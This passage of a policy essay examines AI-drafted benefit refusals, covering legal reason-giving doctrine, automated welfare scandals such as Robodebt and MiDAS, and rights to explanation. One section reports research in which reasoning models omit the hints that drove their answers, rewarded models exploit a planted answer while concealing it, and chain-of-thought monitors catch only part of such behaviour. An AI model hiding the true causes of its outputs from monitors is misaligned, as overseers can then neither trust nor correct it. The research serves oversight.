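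Two further experiments are relevant to how an agency describes its system. When Carro and Lagnado added a company that had skipped safety tests on the AI, participants blamed the user less but judged the AI about the same. When the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that acted on its instructions, average blame for a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28.

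If people judge official decisions in the same way, recording which manager set the time limit could shift some of the blame away from the caseworker. Describing the system as many technical parts could instead make every human seem less responsible. Participants' readiness to blame the AI is a separate danger, since software cannot be held accountable for a refusal.

### Which conditions of review have support

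Among the conditions that adoption seems to require, the strongest evidence is for making an output no harder to correct than to accept. This evidence comes from a large randomised experiment, although its participants were annotating data rather than deciding claims. The evidence for using reviewers who know the subject and are doing their own job is weaker because it comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways.

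Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the system. The Dane County judge could draw on the case and the hearing, and usefully departed from the system's advice. The Dutch civil servants had only a score without reasons, and the lawyers in *Mata* went back to ChatGPT to check its citations. These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of independent evidence, but a reviewer without it has no basis for disagreeing with the system.

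Asking the caseworker for a provisional view before she sees the draft is promising but unproven. Participants in the West Point study gave their own answer first, and few then followed wrong advice. But the published comparison is between cadets and the public, so it doesn't show whether answering first made the difference. This step would also add considerable work, because forming a proper view of a claim takes most of the effort the model was meant to save.

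Several other measures have not been tested in benefits work, including a minimum reading time, a list of what the summary omits, a short statement of reasons in the caseworker's own words, and a second reviewer. An agency could test them without putting claimants at risk by using closed claims whose correct result it knows. For example, it could give half its caseworkers the list of omitted documents, plant the same errors in both groups' drafts, and count how many each group finds in ten minutes and in an hour.

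## Whether a machine's stated reasons can serve as the institution's reasons

A short statement of reasons in the caseworker's own words would also matter in court. If the claimant sues, the judge may have to uphold or set aside the refusal based on the reasons the agency gave at the time. If a model wrote those reasons, the court must first decide whether they are the agency's.

### The grounds an agency must stand on

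The American rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). In the late 1930s the managers of a utility company bought its preferred stock while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganisation, refused to let them exchange that stock for shares in the new company, citing court decisions about the duties managers owe to shareholders. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order. The SEC's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court would not consider them because the SEC had not relied on them when it acted. By contrast, a higher court may affirm a lower court's correct result even if the lower court reached it for a wrong reason.

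A party that wins on this point may still lose later. When *SEC v. Chenery Corp* returned to the Supreme Court in 1947, Justice Murphy wrote that the SEC had "recast its rationale and reached the same result", and this time the Court upheld the order.

The rule still has broad support. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, it was apparently the only issue on which all the justices agreed in *Calcutt*, a recent banking case. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that the rule is too categorical, because letting an agency rely on a later rationale is sometimes sensible. The rule's scope has also been in some doubt since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* to decide for themselves what statutes mean. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* discusses a judge's suggestion that *Chenery* may no longer cover pure questions of statutory interpretation.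 The rule should still apply to most disability refusals, because how much weight a specialist's report deserves is not such a question.

English courts take a similar approach. In *Ermakov* (1996), Westminster council refused to house a man who said that harassment had driven his family from their home in Greece. The council wrote to him that it was not satisfied the harassment had happened. After the man sued, the housing officer swore that he had believed him but thought the family could reasonably have stayed anyway. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision, holding that an authority may clarify the reasons in its letter but should not normally replace them.

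Both rules treat the date of a reason as evidence of whether anyone acted on it, but that evidence is weaker when a language model writes the reasons. The model can produce a refusal and plausible grounds for it within seconds of each other, so the grounds pass a test based on timing even if they had nothing to do with the result. If a court sends the case back, the agency can also have the model rewrite the reasons with almost no effort.

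### Whose grounds they are

*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case about terminated humanities grants, shows how a court may treat reasons that a chatbot wrote. Judge McMahon (2026) found no evidence that the two DOGE employees had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's rationales, which they had asked it to keep under 120 characters. The government could not identify a single grant that an employee had spared because he disagreed with the chatbot. The judge therefore refused to treat ChatGPT and the government as distinct actors. The signature of the endowment's acting chairman on the termination letters was no better evidence of thought, because DOGE had put it there, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

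This ruling allowed the grant holders to use the chatbot's reasons against the government. That does not mean an agency could use such reasons in its own defence. It is fair to hold an agency to reasons it sent out unread, because it chose to send them, but the agency has still not considered the case. McMahon did not have to decide whether an agency could rely on such reasons, because she ruled on constitutional grounds and on DOGE's lack of authority. She declined to hear the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which courts usually apply *Chenery*.

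*Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, by Orbea and Froude of the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, suggests how a court might approach those claims. They would have courts look harder at the use of AI when the statute leaves the agency wide room for value judgements, when the AI drafts or analyses instead of retrieving facts, and when rights or safety are at stake. A drafted refusal of disability benefit would get close scrutiny on at least the last two grounds. They worry less about summaries because officials can make sure that nothing relevant is missing, but a caseworker with ten minutes for a file of several hundred pages cannot do that.

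### Cause, explanation and justification

People who argue about AI and reasons often confuse cause, explanation and justification. The *cause* of an output is whatever in the system and the file produced it. An *explanation* is an account of that cause and may be true or false. A *justification* is a set of facts and rules that makes the decision legally right, whatever caused it.

Suppose a claimant's file shows that she earns more than the benefit programme allows. The model drafts a refusal letter that gives her earnings as the reason and cites the correct figure and regulation. An auditor then changes only the date on her specialist's report, making it recent, and reruns the model, which now drafts an award. The old date caused the refusal, and her earnings apparently made no difference. The letter gives a correct justification, since the law does bar her from the benefit, but a false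 explanation of why the model refused her.

This claimant has little to complain about, especially if the caseworker checked her pay slips before signing. But the model will also refuse a claimant who earns nothing if her report is old, and her letter will give some other ground. An agency that judges the model by the quality of its letters would miss the fault, because each letter gives a respectable reason and none mentions the report's date.

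An explanation can also be accurate without justifying the decision. If the letter told the claimant that the agency had discounted her report because it was fourteen months old, that would be accurate, but it would not justify the decision unless some rule allowed the agency to discount reports of that age.

In the grants case, even the explanations were poor. ChatGPT flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws as related to diversity, equity and inclusion because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", which does not explain the classification. McMahon found the cause in the employees' aim of eliminating grants they associated with disfavoured ideas, and held that it made no difference whether the individual classifications were coherent.

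Governments can also leave the software out of their stated reasons. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes the US State Department's 2025 policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, there were reports of 1,400 visa revocations. The department at first cited a 1952 immigration statute for its decisions and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It did not explain what part the AI tool had played.

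Courts usually accept a justification without asking what caused the decision, but there are limits. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The Secretary of Commerce said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The Court accepted that a secretary could reasonably ask the question, but sent the decision back because the evidence showed that the voting rights reason was contrived. An agency would have a similar problem if it knew its model refused claims because of old reports but kept sending letters that gave earnings as the reason.

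### How often stated reasoning leaves out the cause

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, looks like a record of what caused the answer. Researchers call it faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. They cannot read the cause directly from the model, so they introduce a known cause and check whether the text mentions it.

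*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. Two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and another hid the answer in the question's metadata. The paper examined the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, where the hint had very probably made the difference. Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and R1's in 39 per cent. For hints that a model ought not to use, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 20 and 29 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate a more honest explanation.

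In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a planted wrong answer. The model learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of questions. In five of the six settings, its chain of thought mentioned this shortcut less than 2 per cent of the time, and often contained an argument for the wrong answer instead.

These were exam questions, and a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When a model needs written steps to reach its answer, it is less able to leave out what matters. A benefit claim could involve either kind of reasoning. A model needs written steps to work out earnings over several irregular months, but it can discount an old report without them.

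Developers now describe the chain of thought as useful for monitoring but incomplete. More than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that reading a model's chain of thought gives a valuable but fragile chance to catch misbehaviour, and that some will go unnoticed. OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) that, across 13 evaluations, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

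*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (March 2026) examined whether models could change how they write their reasoning when told to. One task was to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions 2.7 per cent of the time in its chain of thought and 61.9 per cent of the time in its final answer. The researchers were cautiously optimistic, because a model that cannot control its reasoning text will have difficulty hiding things there. They did not know why control was so low.

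A refusal letter is a final answer, which a model can shape much more easily than its chain of thought. The agency could keep the chain of thought as well, if its supplier provides the full text. An auditor who found repeated remarks about old reports there would have a good lead on the one-year rule. But if the chain of thought never mentioned the age of a report, that would be weak evidence that age played no part.

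### If human reasoning is opaque too

People also misreport the causes of their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when asked to explain their choice.

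Slosser and Olsen (2025) argue in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* that if an AI system can produce reasons as good as a human's, it doesn't matter that the reasons reflect nobody's motives. Nobody can say in mechanical detail how a brain or a language model reaches a legal decision, and the law has never required officials to give such an account. It requires them to show that the decision fits the law, and Slosser and Olsen see no reason to require more of a machine.

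Sarid and Ben-Zvi argued in 2023 that administrative law looks for motivating reasons, the considerations that an official actually took into account. On their view "humans are not 'black boxes'", because we routinely ask people for their reasons, accept the answers as informative and use them to examine the decision. Slosser and Olsen reply that an official's private motive may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision. They argue that if any motive matters, it is the institution's, which an official has to reconstruct when explaining a decision. They add that people tend to fit explanations to their conduct afterwards, and that this is a major reason why the law requires reviewable reasons.

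This seems right about the single letter. If the claimant earns too much, the refusal is just as lawful when a machine writes it. The argument is weaker where lawfulness depends on what caused the decision, as in the census case or any claim of discrimination. A model that refused more claims from one ethnic group could give an adequate justification for each refusal, and the wrong could be found only by examining what caused the refusals.

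It also undervalues what happens after someone gives a reason. If a caseworker tells a tribunal that she discounted a report because the claimant's back had since improved, the tribunal can ask what showed the improvement. Her reason also binds her to some extent. If another claimant has an equally old report but a condition that never improves, she must give that report weight or explain why not. A model will also answer follow-up questions, but its answer is newly generated text that might not describe what produced the first draft, and a reason it gives in one case does not commit it to anything in the next.

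An agency can partly make up for this by adopting the stated reason as written policy and testing whether the model follows it. The agency can change the date on the report or the evidence of improvement, then run the file again. A caseworker given the altered file would remember her first decision, so a model is easier to test this way than a person. The agency is then committed to the reason, as Slosser and Olsen want. This would not satisfy Pasquale, who thinks a person should work out the reasons in the first place.

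### The interpreter's trap

Even a truthful explanation can make a decision look better founded than it is. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, a researcher's summary of an article on the COMPAS risk tool, argues that explanations can turn a system's uncertainty into a reason an official can cite.

The company that sells COMPAS treats its method of calculating risk scores as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant whose judge had cited his high score at sentencing argued that he could not challenge a calculation he was not allowed to see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the tool, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and the judge gave other factors that independently supported the sentence.

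According to the article, the judge cannot comfortably follow the score or depart from it. The score rests on disputed data, such as arrests, but it looks more objective than the judge's own discretion. A judge who follows a high score can point to science if anyone complains, whereas one who departs from it must justify the decision personally and may take the blame if the defendant reoffends. Software that explains the score adds a convenient phrase for the record, such as "prior arrests".

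A stated reason such as "high risk because of three prior arrests" can hide the uncertainty of a prediction. Suppose that 60 per cent of past defendants with a certain score reoffended. The stated reason is easier to write in a judgment than the score alone, but it omits the 40 per cent who did not reoffend. Even if it correctly describes how the tool produced the score, it doesn't make the prediction any more certain or show why arrests should lengthen a sentence. The condition in *Loomis*, that independent factors support the sentence, is only a partial safeguard, since a judge can usually find one to cite, whatever role the score played.

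The article is a conceptual case study and does not measure how often judges fall into the trap. The research on risk scores suggests that many do not, because judges often override the scores. The incentives the article describes may be stronger for a caseworker with a daily quota, who has to write a page to reject a draft and nothing to accept it.

The article proposes using "glass-box" models, whose workings anyone can follow, instead of trying to explain opaque ones, and giving people an effective right to contest the result. For tools like COMPAS, this change may lose little accuracy. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, at roughly 65 per cent. The article recommends glass-box models particularly for structured data of this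 kind. But when a program has to read several hundred pages of doctors' letters, the agency will probably have to check the reasons some other way.

### Checking the reasons against the statute

One test of a stated reason is whether it would support the decision under the statute. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that applies this test to CalFresh, California's version of the main US food assistance programme. A language model translates each eligibility regulation into a logical rule, stored with its citation, and then translates the explanation in the agency's notice into logical form. A program called a solver checks whether the rules, the explanation, the facts and the outcome can all be true together. If they cannot, it returns a small set of provisions involved in the conflict.

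In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his gross income was too high for a household of one. He had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance, a total of $2,678.41, against a limit of $2,082. The rule makes anyone above the limit ineligible, so the solver found the notice consistent. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the explanation alone, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the regulation on gross income.

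They repeated this with 50 cases from the state's register of appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Every case appeared once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The system classified 97.7 per cent correctly, and all the errors were in the student cases. It was worse at naming the provision at fault, scoring between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and superfluous provisions.

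The test was easy because its contradictions were all ones that no official would write, such as telling a claimant that her income is over the limit and that she therefore qualifies. It does not show that the system would catch a plausible letter that cites the wrong rule or overlooks an exception. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their cases were simplified, that each depended on a single provision, and that logical rules cannot fully capture open-ended standards. Deciding whether a damaged back rules out desk work requires applying such a standard.

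The method checks only justification. It would correctly pass the letter about the claimant's earnings, but it would not reveal that the date on her report had driven the result. It also depends on where the facts come from. In the study, they came from the appeal decision, which set out the evidence on both sides. If a benefits agency instead gave the solver its model's two-page summary, the specialist's report would be missing from both the facts and the letter, so the two would agree.

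## Whether the person affected can find out whom to challenge, and on what

To object that the summary omits her specialist's report, the claimant must first learn that the agency used a summary, obtain a copy, and find a body with the power to act on the omission. Court records give some idea of how people fare when they try.

### What 168 contested cases have in common

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people formally contested a decision that an algorithm had helped to make. He searched two legal databases, reviewed about 800 initial results, and added enforcement actions by American regulators and cases that journalists, academics and campaigners had reported. The cases come from seven fields, including employment, housing, policing and government benefits, and about four in five are American.

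Stewart distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail. A person may not know why the decision went against her, which he calls opacity. She may have an explanation but no way to test whether it is true. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or the appeal body may have no clear standards for judging it. Or she may win, but nobody corrects the error. He judged that the main obstacle was a lack of evidence she could test in about three-quarters of the cases, and opacity in only 7 per cent. Opacity may be more common, since people who don't know why they lost are less likely to sue.

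Of the 120 cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. Any settlement of at least $50,000 counted as a success. The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. In four cases, people received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four challenges failed.

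These figures don't mean that a claimant who gets the file has a 93 per cent chance of winning, because lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and people drop weak ones once they have seen the evidence. Stewart acknowledges both effects and does not claim that access causes success. Part of the link between access and success also comes from his definitions. He counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, for example that it penalised applicants over 50, and anyone who can do that already has the beginnings of a good case.

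The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Stewart, who classified every case himself. He reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same view on access in 47, but nobody else checked his classifications. The number of finished cases without access is 11 in one table, 13 in another and 14 in the appendix's list of cases. He also discusses three cases as losses despite access, although the appendix records all three as having no access. The gap between the groups is too wide for these errors to erase, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

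Stewart counts Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and *K.W. v. Armstrong* in Idaho as successful challenges with full access to the evidence. All three took years, and the people affected faced a different obstacle in each.

### Robodebt and the debts that recipients had to disprove

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Its purpose was to find people who had received more in benefits than their earnings allowed. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the scheme typically spread the annual figure evenly across the year. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits. Averaging gives him A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which he truthfully reported earning nothing. Sheehy and Ng count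 Robodebt as AI under a broad definition, although the calculation is simple arithmetic.

Officials used to seek records from employers before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find pay slips, sometimes several years old, to show that the average was wrong, and the debt stood if she couldn't. In internal advice, government lawyers assumed that anyone with such a debt must have failed to report a change in income. The official inquiry into the scheme called this "an extraordinary assumption" in a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia.

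Sheehy and Ng report that many recipients did not realise there was anything to dispute because they assumed a person had calculated and checked the debt. In 2017 the government took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, without warning and despite an agreed payment plan, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

Some people who appealed won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous first-tier tribunal decisions struck down income averaging. But these decisions were unpublished and each settled only the debt under appeal, so the department could accept each loss and keep averaging everyone else's income. The department stopped averaging in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

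The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, gave a fuller account of who knew what when it reported in July 2023. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. But Social Services warned Human Services in January and February 2015 that the law would need to change, and a brief to the human services minister that January raised the same possibility.

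The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate because doing so "would not add value in the public interest", a decision Jones criticised in *Fearful and forceless*. The NACC later did investigate, and its *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers during work on a Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, when the Ombudsman was asking about the scheme in 2017, two years before it ended.

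The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Canberra Daily reports that it had too little admissible evidence, because criminal courts could not hear key admissions made during the investigation. An inquiry that makes officials explain themselves can therefore leave prosecutors with less usable evidence.

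A separate disciplinary process found that twelve public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to Ransley's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code*. Only four still worked for the public service and faced sanctions, Information Age's *Failure of government public servants breached code over robo* reports. The sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. Two of the twelve had run the Department of Human Services, and Austaxpolicy's *Australian Public Service Commissioner releases Robodebt Code of Conduct inquiry report* explains that former agency heads could not be sanctioned. Parliament had to amend the law in 2024 to make clear that the inquiry could investigate them.

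The recipients' main remedy was money. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the government agreed in 2020 to repay more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in unlawful demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the government also consented to court declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made. The Royal Commission's evidence let the recipients' lawyers reopen that settlement, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. Payments to people who chose an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 of an estimated 450,000 affected people registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest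 class action settlement approved*, so the A$475 million averages A$3,800 per registered person.

### MiDAS and accusations that people never saw

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that could issue a fraud finding without any official looking at the case. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared people's claims with employers' wage reports and, like Robodebt, sometimes spread earnings over weeks in which the person had not worked. When the figures disagreed, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking once the benefits ended. Anyone who failed to reply within ten days could receive a fraud finding by default.

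The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. People had 30 days to appeal, but many first heard of the accusation when the agency took their tax refund, after that deadline had passed.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and reversed about 93 per cent. Some people whose findings were reversed may still have been overpaid by mistake, but fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two sets of figures can't establish.

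Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the agency had taken, sued it in September 2015 on behalf of others in his position. The agency argued that he had missed a six-month deadline, which it counted from the fraud notice, and a state appeals court agreed. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that decision, ruling that the deadline ran from the day the agency took the property. The agency then argued that people could not claim damages from the state for a breach of the state constitution's guarantee of due process, meaning fair procedure. It lost by four votes to three in 2022 and agreed to pay $20 million that October. Stewart dates the outcome to 2024, nine years after Bauserman sued. The courts spent most of that time on deadlines and on whether anyone could sue at all, long after the agency's own review had found how often the software was wrong.

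### K.W. v. Armstrong and the secret formula

In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities whose state aid was cut knew which department was responsible and could appeal, but the department would not show them how it had calculated the amount. The aid let them live in their own communities. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and a spreadsheet program used the answers to calculate a budget and generate the notice. When some budgets fell sharply and people asked why, the department said the formula was a trade secret. The recipients sued in 2012 with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho.

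Sunayana Rane's 2025 paper on AI and due process, *Position*, describes what emerged after the court rejected the claim of secrecy. The department had built the tool from only 733 data points after discarding more than half of its records, and some important groups were underrepresented. It had not carried out the annual recalculations it admitted were necessary. By its own estimate, the tool would give 15 per cent of people an inadequate budget.

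Appeals were supposed to correct budgets that were too small. But someone who knows only that her budget has fallen can say little at a hearing except that she needs the money. The process was also too complicated for most participants to manage alone, and 39 per cent had no legal guardian to help. If having too small a budget and having no guardian were independent, about 6 in every 100 participants were in both situations. In 2016 the court held that the notices violated due process because participants could hardly tell from them why their budgets had fallen.

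Disclosure achieved so much because Idaho's tool was simple enough for an expert to find its faults. Rane argues that agencies should not use modern AI for decisions that require due process, because even its makers cannot fully explain a particular output. Idaho's tool is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. The department could have explained its formula but refused to, and better data, regular checks and a fuller notice would have removed most of the objections.

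### Who answered, and after how long

| Case | Who answered | To whom | After how long | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The Australian government, and some officials individually | Federal Court, Royal Commission, anti-corruption and public service bodies | First settlement 5 years after the scheme began; some payments due 13 years after | Refunds, cancelled debts, A$587 million in compensation, and sanctions for a few officials |
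| MiDAS | Michigan's unemployment agency | Michigan courts | 7 years from lawsuit to settlement, and about 9 to the end of the case | Reversed findings, refunds and $20 million |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | Idaho's health and welfare department | Federal court | 4 years from lawsuit to ruling | Disclosure of the formula, a bar on cuts during the case, and a settlement requiring a new tool |

In each case the institution eventually answered, but formal inquiries made findings against named officials only in Australia. The tribunals and courts that recipients had gone to did not make those findings. A tribunal deciding whether one person owes A$3,000 has little reason to ask who briefed the Cabinet. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the Horizon convictions, too, the responsibility of senior people became clear only after wider inquiries.

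Idaho's participants got the most useful remedy soonest, partly because the court stopped the cuts while the case continued, so they did not have to borrow money or miss care in the meantime. In Michigan and Australia, the government collected the alleged debts before disputes over them were resolved, so each year of delay hurt the people it had accused more than it hurt the government.

### Police reports with a missing first draft

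A criminal defendant may know which officer accused her but be unable to tell which words in the police report are his. In 2024 Axon, which sells body cameras to police forces, launched Draft One, a program that writes reports from the camera's audio. It transcribes the recording, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative with gaps for details that the officer must add. The officer edits and signs the report. In many places he signs under penalty of perjury or repeats the narrative in a sworn warrant application.

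From then on the text is the officer's own account. Prosecutors base their charging decisions on it, and most defendants plead guilty without anyone cross-examining him. If there is a trial a year later, he will probably reread the report to refresh his memory.

Suppose an AI-drafted report of a traffic stop states that the driver "appeared nervous". The officer may have noticed her hands shaking, or the model may have generated a phrase common in police reports that he left in. The recording may not show which happened, because a body camera faces away from the officer and misses much of what he sees. The first draft would show whether the phrase was there before he edited it. Without that draft, an officer can blame the software for his own false statement, or be unable to prove that he wrote an accurate one himself.

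The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to keep the original draft. A company product manager had explained that storing drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Not storing them mostly spares departments from answering questions from the defence, though departments may well see this as an advantage.

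Some American states have since made rules for police reports written with generative AI. A Utah law of 2025 requires police to disclose that AI was used, and the officer must certify that he has checked the report for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires the report to name the program. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and record who used the program and which footage it drew on. A defence lawyer in Utah therefore learns that AI contributed to the report, while one in California can also find out which words the officer changed.

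California's law adds that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This is fair to an officer who corrects a mistake, because the defence cannot treat the model's error as his earlier account. However, comparing the draft with the final report doesn't show why he left a phrase unchanged. If he kept "appeared nervous", he may have remembered it that way or may not have read the sentence.

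### What European law lets a person ask

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on how much a person can find out when a company claims that its scoring method is secret. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court held in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about how it assessed her. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcement declined to enforce that decision, and she had to sue again.

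In February 2025 the Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company responsible actually applied to their data. A formula alone is not enough, because the person might not understand it. The company might meet this duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot rule out disclosure before that weighing takes place.

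This would have helped in Idaho, where people had to win a lawsuit to overcome the secrecy argument. In the benefit case, the agency might object that the ruling concerns automated decisions, whereas a caseworker decided this claim. The claimant would then have to argue, as in the earlier SCHUFA case, that the caseworker relied so heavily on the model that its output was the real decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids much of that argument. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and that an organisation takes "on the basis of" output from most kinds of high-risk system, even if a person signed them. The person affected can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The agency therefore could not refer the claimant to its contractor. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not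 already provide such a right, and other laws can restrict it. The postponement of the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 will probably also delay its practical effect.

An agency could comply with Article 86 by telling the claimant that a model had summarised her file and that the medical evidence was insufficient. The article gives her no express right to see the summary. She might get it under her separate right to a copy of her personal data, if she thought to ask and the agency had kept it.

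### Letting the person test the system

Stewart proposes to fill this gap with a right to test the system. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for access to a copy of the system, on which she could run altered versions of her case up to 50 times. The organisation would have to provide the version that made the original decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in her favour. She would see the results but not the model's internal workings, which should reduce disputes over trade secrets.

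Stewart's proposal lets the person affected choose which changes to test, whereas the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling leaves the company to choose which changes to tell her about. The benefit claimant could test a different date on her specialist's report herself, without waiting for an auditor. If the new date turned the refusal into an award, she would have grounds for an appeal, and the agency would have to justify the difference. It might have a good reason, since old medical evidence can be less informative, and the tribunal would have to decide whether that reason applied to her.

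The agency might reply that its caseworker had reached the same conclusion independently. Stewart answers that if the output influenced the caseworker, the agency must explain why that output changes with the date, and if it did not, one may ask why the agency uses the system.

Language models complicate the test because they can give different answers to the same file. If the model drafts an award in one of ten runs of the unchanged file, a single award after she alters the date is weak evidence that the date mattered. Running each version ten times would use 20 of her 50 tests to check one suspicion. Stewart's thresholds for systems that produce scores rest partly on informal testing, and he says regulators would need to adjust them.

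She would also first have to suspect the date. Stewart suggests standard, automated sets of tests and public funding for people who can help, and he concedes that most people may need such help. His plan for introducing the right has other gaps. It leaves government benefits, one of the seven fields he studied, off the list of those that would get full access. For fraud detection, he would allow access only through licensed representatives, because fraudsters could learn from the tests how to avoid detection. A person MiDAS had accused in Michigan would therefore have needed a representative to test anything.

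Sheehy and Ng propose supplying the help by default. An AI system could approve a benefit on its own, but a human would have to review every refusal, and an advocate would argue for the person refused. A separate body would monitor the system for fairness and accuracy. This would cost more than a testing website, and the human reviewer could miss the same omissions as the caseworker. But an advocate with 200 refused clients might notice that many of them had old medical reports, which none of them could have discovered alone. She could test whether the date mattered in a few files and take the results to a tribunal. A win would help her other clients only if it bound the agency beyond that one case, which the tribunal decisions against Robodebt did not do.

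## What each account of the danger leaves out

Suppose an advocate runs these tests and establishes that the old date on the specialist's report caused the refusal. An engineer might conclude that the model has the wrong aim, because the law doesn't call for discounting old reports. An administrative lawyer might conclude that nobody at the agency authorised the discount or can defend it. Both would be right about this refusal. It is easier to judge whether their accounts of the danger compete by looking at agencies that have only one of the two faults.

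### The same claim at four agencies

Suppose four agencies pay the same benefit under the same statute, which lets officials discount an old medical report only if the claimant's condition may have changed since. Two use an aligned model, which follows that rule but sometimes misses a page of a bad scan. The other two use a misaligned model, which discounts every report more than a year old. One agency in each pair is legible. Its refusal letters give the true ground, list the documents behind it and name an official who can change how the agency weighs evidence. The other agency is illegible and writes only that the medical evidence was insufficient.

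| Agency | Who is harmed | Who could notice | Who could repair it | Problem on the alignment account | Problem on the legibility account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned and legible | The few claimants whose files the model misreads | The claimant, from the list of documents | The caseworker or a tribunal | An error rate to reduce | None |
| Aligned but illegible | The same few, plus people who needed only one more document | An auditor could count errors, but a claimant could not identify hers | A tribunal that hears the claim afresh | An error rate to reduce | Nobody can defend the refusal |
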